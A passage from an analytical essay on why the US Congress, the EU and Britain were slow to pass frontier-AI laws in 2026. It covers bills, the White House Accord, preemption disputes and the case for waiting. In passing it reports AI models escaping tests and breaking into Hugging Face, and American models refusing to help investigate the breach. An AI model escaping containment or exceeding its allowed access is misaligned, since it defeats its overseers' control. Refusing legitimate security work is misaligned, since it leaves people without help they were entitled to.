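| Leaders do not know | Few bills, and more of them once someone explains the problem | Leaders who describe the danger well and still do not act |
| They disagree about the remedy | Many rival bills, and talks that fail over particular clauses | An agreed text that goes nowhere |
| They have reasons to wait | Arguments against acting now, and action once the reason is gone | Delay that outlasts the reason |
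| Their institutions are slow | Delay even when leaders agree, and faster action by bodies with fewer steps | Quick laws on other urgent subjects |

Several of these can be true at once, and a different one may apply to each leader.

### Congress in September 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Anthropic then reported similar incidents. Alarm in Congress peaked after September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

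For a few days, a law looked close. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The negotiators were Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Republicans Ted Cruz of Texas and John Thune of South Dakota, the majority leader. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cited people close to the talks who said that Coxon's resignation had largely prompted the bill.

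When Congress returned from its summer recess on September 14, the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign for the November elections. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, as saying that if Congress rushed into an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, disagreed with both and called for a special session on AI.

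Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tests frontier models, keeps advanced chips from China, and would defend hospitals and power grids against AI-enabled attacks. His announcement gave no date and did not say which officials would attend, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). There seems to be no public report that the briefing took place. The private session that Bernie Sanders held two days after the announcement could not replace it, because none of his three speakers could tell senators what the government's secret tests had found.

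On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that their talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated. The bill had been nearly ready 19 days earlier, and still nobody had published a text.

### What the leaders knew

Ignorance is a poor explanation for this failure. Everyone who controlled the timetable had heard the warnings, and members had been proposing safety rules well before the incidents. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (October 2025) described several such bills from both parties.

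But hearing a warning is the most basic kind of understanding. Johnson also told CNN that lawmakers should handle AI as they had handled past technologies. That advice is sensible if AI is changing about as fast as those technologies did, and much less sensible if the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every few months. He may simply think the old approach worked well, but nothing he said suggests he had a view of where AI would be in a year.

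Ignorance may explain more of the inaction among ordinary members. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 representatives, or 6% of the House, founded a caucus on AI safety in November. Seven of them were Republicans. Most of the other 409 members have presumably heard the same news, and staying out of a caucus is weak evidence of what they know.

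### The quarrel over state laws

The evidence for disagreement is much stronger. The most persistent dispute, over whether a federal law should override state AI laws (preemption), predates the incidents of 2026. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove a provision by Cruz that would have held back state regulation.

The FRONTIER Act shows how much a bill's support can depend on its preemption clause. The version that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would have replaced some state rules with national ones. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, preferred uniform standards to a patchwork of fifty. "The window to get AI policy right is closing," he said in a statement released by Obernolte's office. Many other Democrats considered preemption unacceptable, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

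In November Trahan released a new version that lets states keep stronger laws, which made the bill acceptable to Democrats. That change may well be why Obernolte, the bill's leading Republican, is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

Neither party is united. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, while other Democrats would settle for mandatory safety reviews or reports. Hashim and Irwin add that Democratic leaders resented Trahan for proposing her bill without them. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". His position is closer to that of the Democrat Ted Lieu than to Johnson's.

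Very little of this disagreement is about how fast AI is improving. Even if every member had accepted METR's latest doubling time in September, Cruz and Klobuchar would still have had to decide what would happen to California's laws.

### Elections, lobbying and China

Voters seemed to want action on AI, although legislators commonly put off difficult votes when an election is approaching. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20 in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

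The election mattered more because it would decide who wrote the law. Democrats expected to win both chambers, and some feared that Republicans would force a weaker bill through the "lame duck" session between the election and January, when the new members take their seats. Democrats who expected more power in January had a good reason not to settle in September, however urgent the problem seemed. Democrats did win, so they can set the agenda from January.

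Lobbying explains less of the delay than one might expect, because companies were asking for a law. On September 9 OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now", but Congress did not act. Companies do try to influence what a law would contain. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Hashim edits Transformer, a newsletter that favours stronger rules, but the complaint is specific enough for readers to check against the bill's text.

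Companies may have more influence on the White House. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political fund aligned with Trump. Critics have reason to ask what the company gets in return, though the donation doesn't prove that the money changed any decision.

Politicians use the rivalry with China to argue both for and against passing an AI law quickly. Johnson thought a hurried law would give China the lead, while five Democratic senators argued in August that the lack of a law was already doing so. Their letter (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026) says that unpredictable federal limits on American models push customers towards Chinese ones. It also says that the company that OpenAI's models broke into had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models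 refused to help. Fear of China can't explain the delay by itself if it also leads informed senators to demand a law.

### Slow and fast parts of government

Congress faces several obstacles to passing AI laws. AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so several committees share responsibility for it. LaCasse notes that a select committee would need support from Democrats who might lose influence, because their own committees already oversee AI. Bills that have not passed by January 3, 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. After that, a Democratic Congress will need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to enact a law.

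Yet Congress can move quickly. In 2008 it passed a $700 billion bank rescue 13 days after the Treasury sent its proposal, even though the House rejected the first version. The leaders of both parties backed a single plan that autumn, and the AI bills lack that kind of support. Slow procedures worsen the effects of disagreement, but they probably aren't the main reason for the disagreement over AI.

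California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Their legislators are unlikely to know more about AI than members of Congress do, but Democrats control the governor's office and both chambers in all three states, so they could agree on a remedy more easily. Their laws still take time to have any effect. For example, California approved a register of AI auditors this year, but it is not due until January 2029.

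The executive branch has acted fastest. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, citing a security concern it did not disclose. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut both models down worldwide. The department lifted the restrictions 18 days later. According to the five senators, the department acted quickly but without a public process or any clear standard.

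The security officials in IST's survey also blamed institutions for the gap between judgement and action. Most of those who named an acceptable level of risk thought AI had reached or passed it, but respondents saw no institution ready to act on a warning sign. However, most respondents are advisers or administrators. The gap may instead exist because the politicians who could give an institution the power to respond judge the risk quite differently.

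### The White House Accord

On September 29, the day the Senate talks were reported to have stalled, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the accord's name, "Super Intelligence" means AI of any kind. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The companies also promised to work to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stronger measures. Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

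Trump had scoffed at talk of an AI apocalypse about a week earlier. He may have changed his mind, but political pressure is a simpler explanation. The Reuters/Ipsos poll had just come out, and opposition to data centres was hurting Republicans in many districts. Believing the warnings is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a leader to act on AI.

In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On December 3 the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). That first deadline falls about three months after the signing, far sooner than any law could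 have taken effect. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, and the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores the auditors' findings.

Outsiders may also struggle to see whether it works. The administration finished a separate framework for reviewing new models in August, but it was still secret in October, when two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

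### The bills of December 2026

By December 4 there were three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim and colleagues compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Binding safety standards; limits on how fast AI may improve |
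| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | No release without a licence |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the proposal most relevant to how well legislators understand the pace of AI. Its sponsors released an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would let the government's AI testing centre set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a certain level of human oversight. In effect, the centre could forbid a company from fully automating its AI research. The drafters of that clause evidently had more advanced AI in mind than what existed in 2023.

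The bill would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people or companies. That clause reads like a response to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Most of the bill's provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment, so if Trump signed it on January 3, 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, recently put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third. If he is right, the chance that superintelligence arrives before the rules meant to govern it is at least that high. Most experts expect it much later, but the bill's sponsors are presumably worried about the early dates too. However, a regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

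Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, meaning the strictest rather than the most likely to pass. It has one Republican sponsor, and the other two have none.

### Did incidents persuade leaders more than briefings?

Several politicians named the incidents as their reason for acting. The caucus's founders said the July breach had "underscored the need" for Congress to understand the risks. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, planned a Senate investigation into the breach and sent Altman 16 questions. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, pressed the White House for more oversight in September and warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*).

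However, OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21, only two days before the FRONTIER Act and Lieu's kill switch bill appeared on July 23. That is hardly long enough to write a bill, and FRONTIER grew out of a draft from June. A third bill, which would track AI's ability to improve itself, responds to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. In these cases, explanation seems to have come first, and the incidents then drew more attention to ideas that members already had.

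Coxon's resignation doesn't fit neatly into either category. Reporters covered it as an event, but people were alarmed by his explanation of what the companies were building.

It is hard to separate the two influences because they came together. Suppose a legislator's support for regulation is

$$Y = a + bB + cI + dBI$$

where $B$ is 1 if someone has briefed the legislator and 0 otherwise, and $I$ is 1 once the incidents are public. The coefficient $b$ is the effect of a briefing alone, $c$ is the effect of the incidents alone, and $d$ is the extra effect of having both, for instance because a briefing helps someone make sense of the news. If all we can compare is unbriefed legislators in the spring with briefed ones in the autumn, we learn the sum $b + c + d$ and nothing about its parts. Finding $c$ would take a record of what unbriefed members thought before and after July, and nobody seems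 to have kept one.

Incidents also lead to briefings. Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez missed Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos in May, but ten days after the July disclosure they wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing. The incident seems to have prompted their request, though it may not be the only cause, because a demonstration of models without safeguards had already alarmed Ogles in April.

Neither the incidents nor Coxon's warning produced agreement. His resignation largely prompted the bill that Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating, but their talks stalled within three weeks of the resignation.

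### Europe and Britain

The European Union has the powers that American legislators are still drafting. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

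The AI Act had fixed the date for these powers two years earlier, so they were not a response to the July incidents. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out while legislators were negotiating, and they added rules for general-purpose models before passing the act in 2024. The powers therefore came more than five years after the proposal, even though the EU's institutions had agreed on a text.

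The EU has also chosen to wait. An amendment in force since July 27 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The EU went ahead with its powers over the models themselves, which change fastest, and delayed its rules for uses of AI that spread more slowly. That division makes sense, though the EU may not have chosen it for that reason.

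An early law can still fail to cover what it was meant to regulate. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that had escaped from tests. Some lawyers argue that the act exempts such tests as research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

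Britain's failure to legislate is especially hard to blame on ignorance or slow institutions. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It then won a large majority, which largely gives a British government control of Parliament's timetable. The AI Security Institute also advises ministers on what the models can do. In May 2026, the politicians who signed ControlAI's statement were still asking the government to keep its promise, and no government bill seems to have appeared since.

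The bill that Parliament does have came from outside the government. ControlAI wrote it, and Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. It would make developing superintelligence a crime and require ministers to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such private members' bills very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

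The most likely explanation in Britain is therefore that ministers have chosen not to introduce a bill. They may want to see what the United States does, or they may care more about other bills, and the lack of a bill doesn't show which.

### The case for waiting

A leader who knows exactly how fast AI is improving can still decide to wait, because a law written in a hurry may cover the wrong systems or impose pointless costs. For example, a hasty order led to Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June. Similarly, the drafters who wrote the first draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021 did not foresee the kind of AI that mattered most three years later.

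The decision can be set out as a comparison. Waiting $t$ months is worthwhile if

$$G > q \, t \, D$$

Here $G$ is the value of the better law a government could write later, $q$ is the monthly chance of a disaster that a law passed now would prevent, and $D$ is the damage from that disaster. Nobody knows the real values, but suppose, for illustration, that $D$ is $100 billion. If $q$ is one in a thousand, a six-month wait has an expected cost of $600 million, and a much better law might be worth that. If $q$ is one in a hundred, the expected cost is $6 billion.

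Fast progress increases both sides. Rules written today go out of date sooner, which raises $G$, but more capable models can do more harm, which raises $q$ and $D$. Two leaders can therefore agree about the pace of AI and still disagree about whether to legislate this year.

The argument also has a weakness specific to AI. It assumes a government will know more after waiting, which happens only if somebody is measuring. It also assumes the government will still be able to act. If companies automate AI research, the models might change more in the last month of a delay than in all the months before it.

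A leader who is deliberately waiting to legislate should be able to say what they are waiting for. In September, Johnson named no evidence or date that would change his mind, although he proposed that Congress meet with AI executives. The administration kept its review framework secret, and its testing centre stopped publishing results, so Congress has less to learn from while it waits. The British government has been slower to legislate than it promised, but it has funded an institute that publishes findings on what the models can do.

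Lawmakers can also act on one part of the problem and wait on another. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. The detailed standards, which are harder to get right and would go out of date fastest, would come later.
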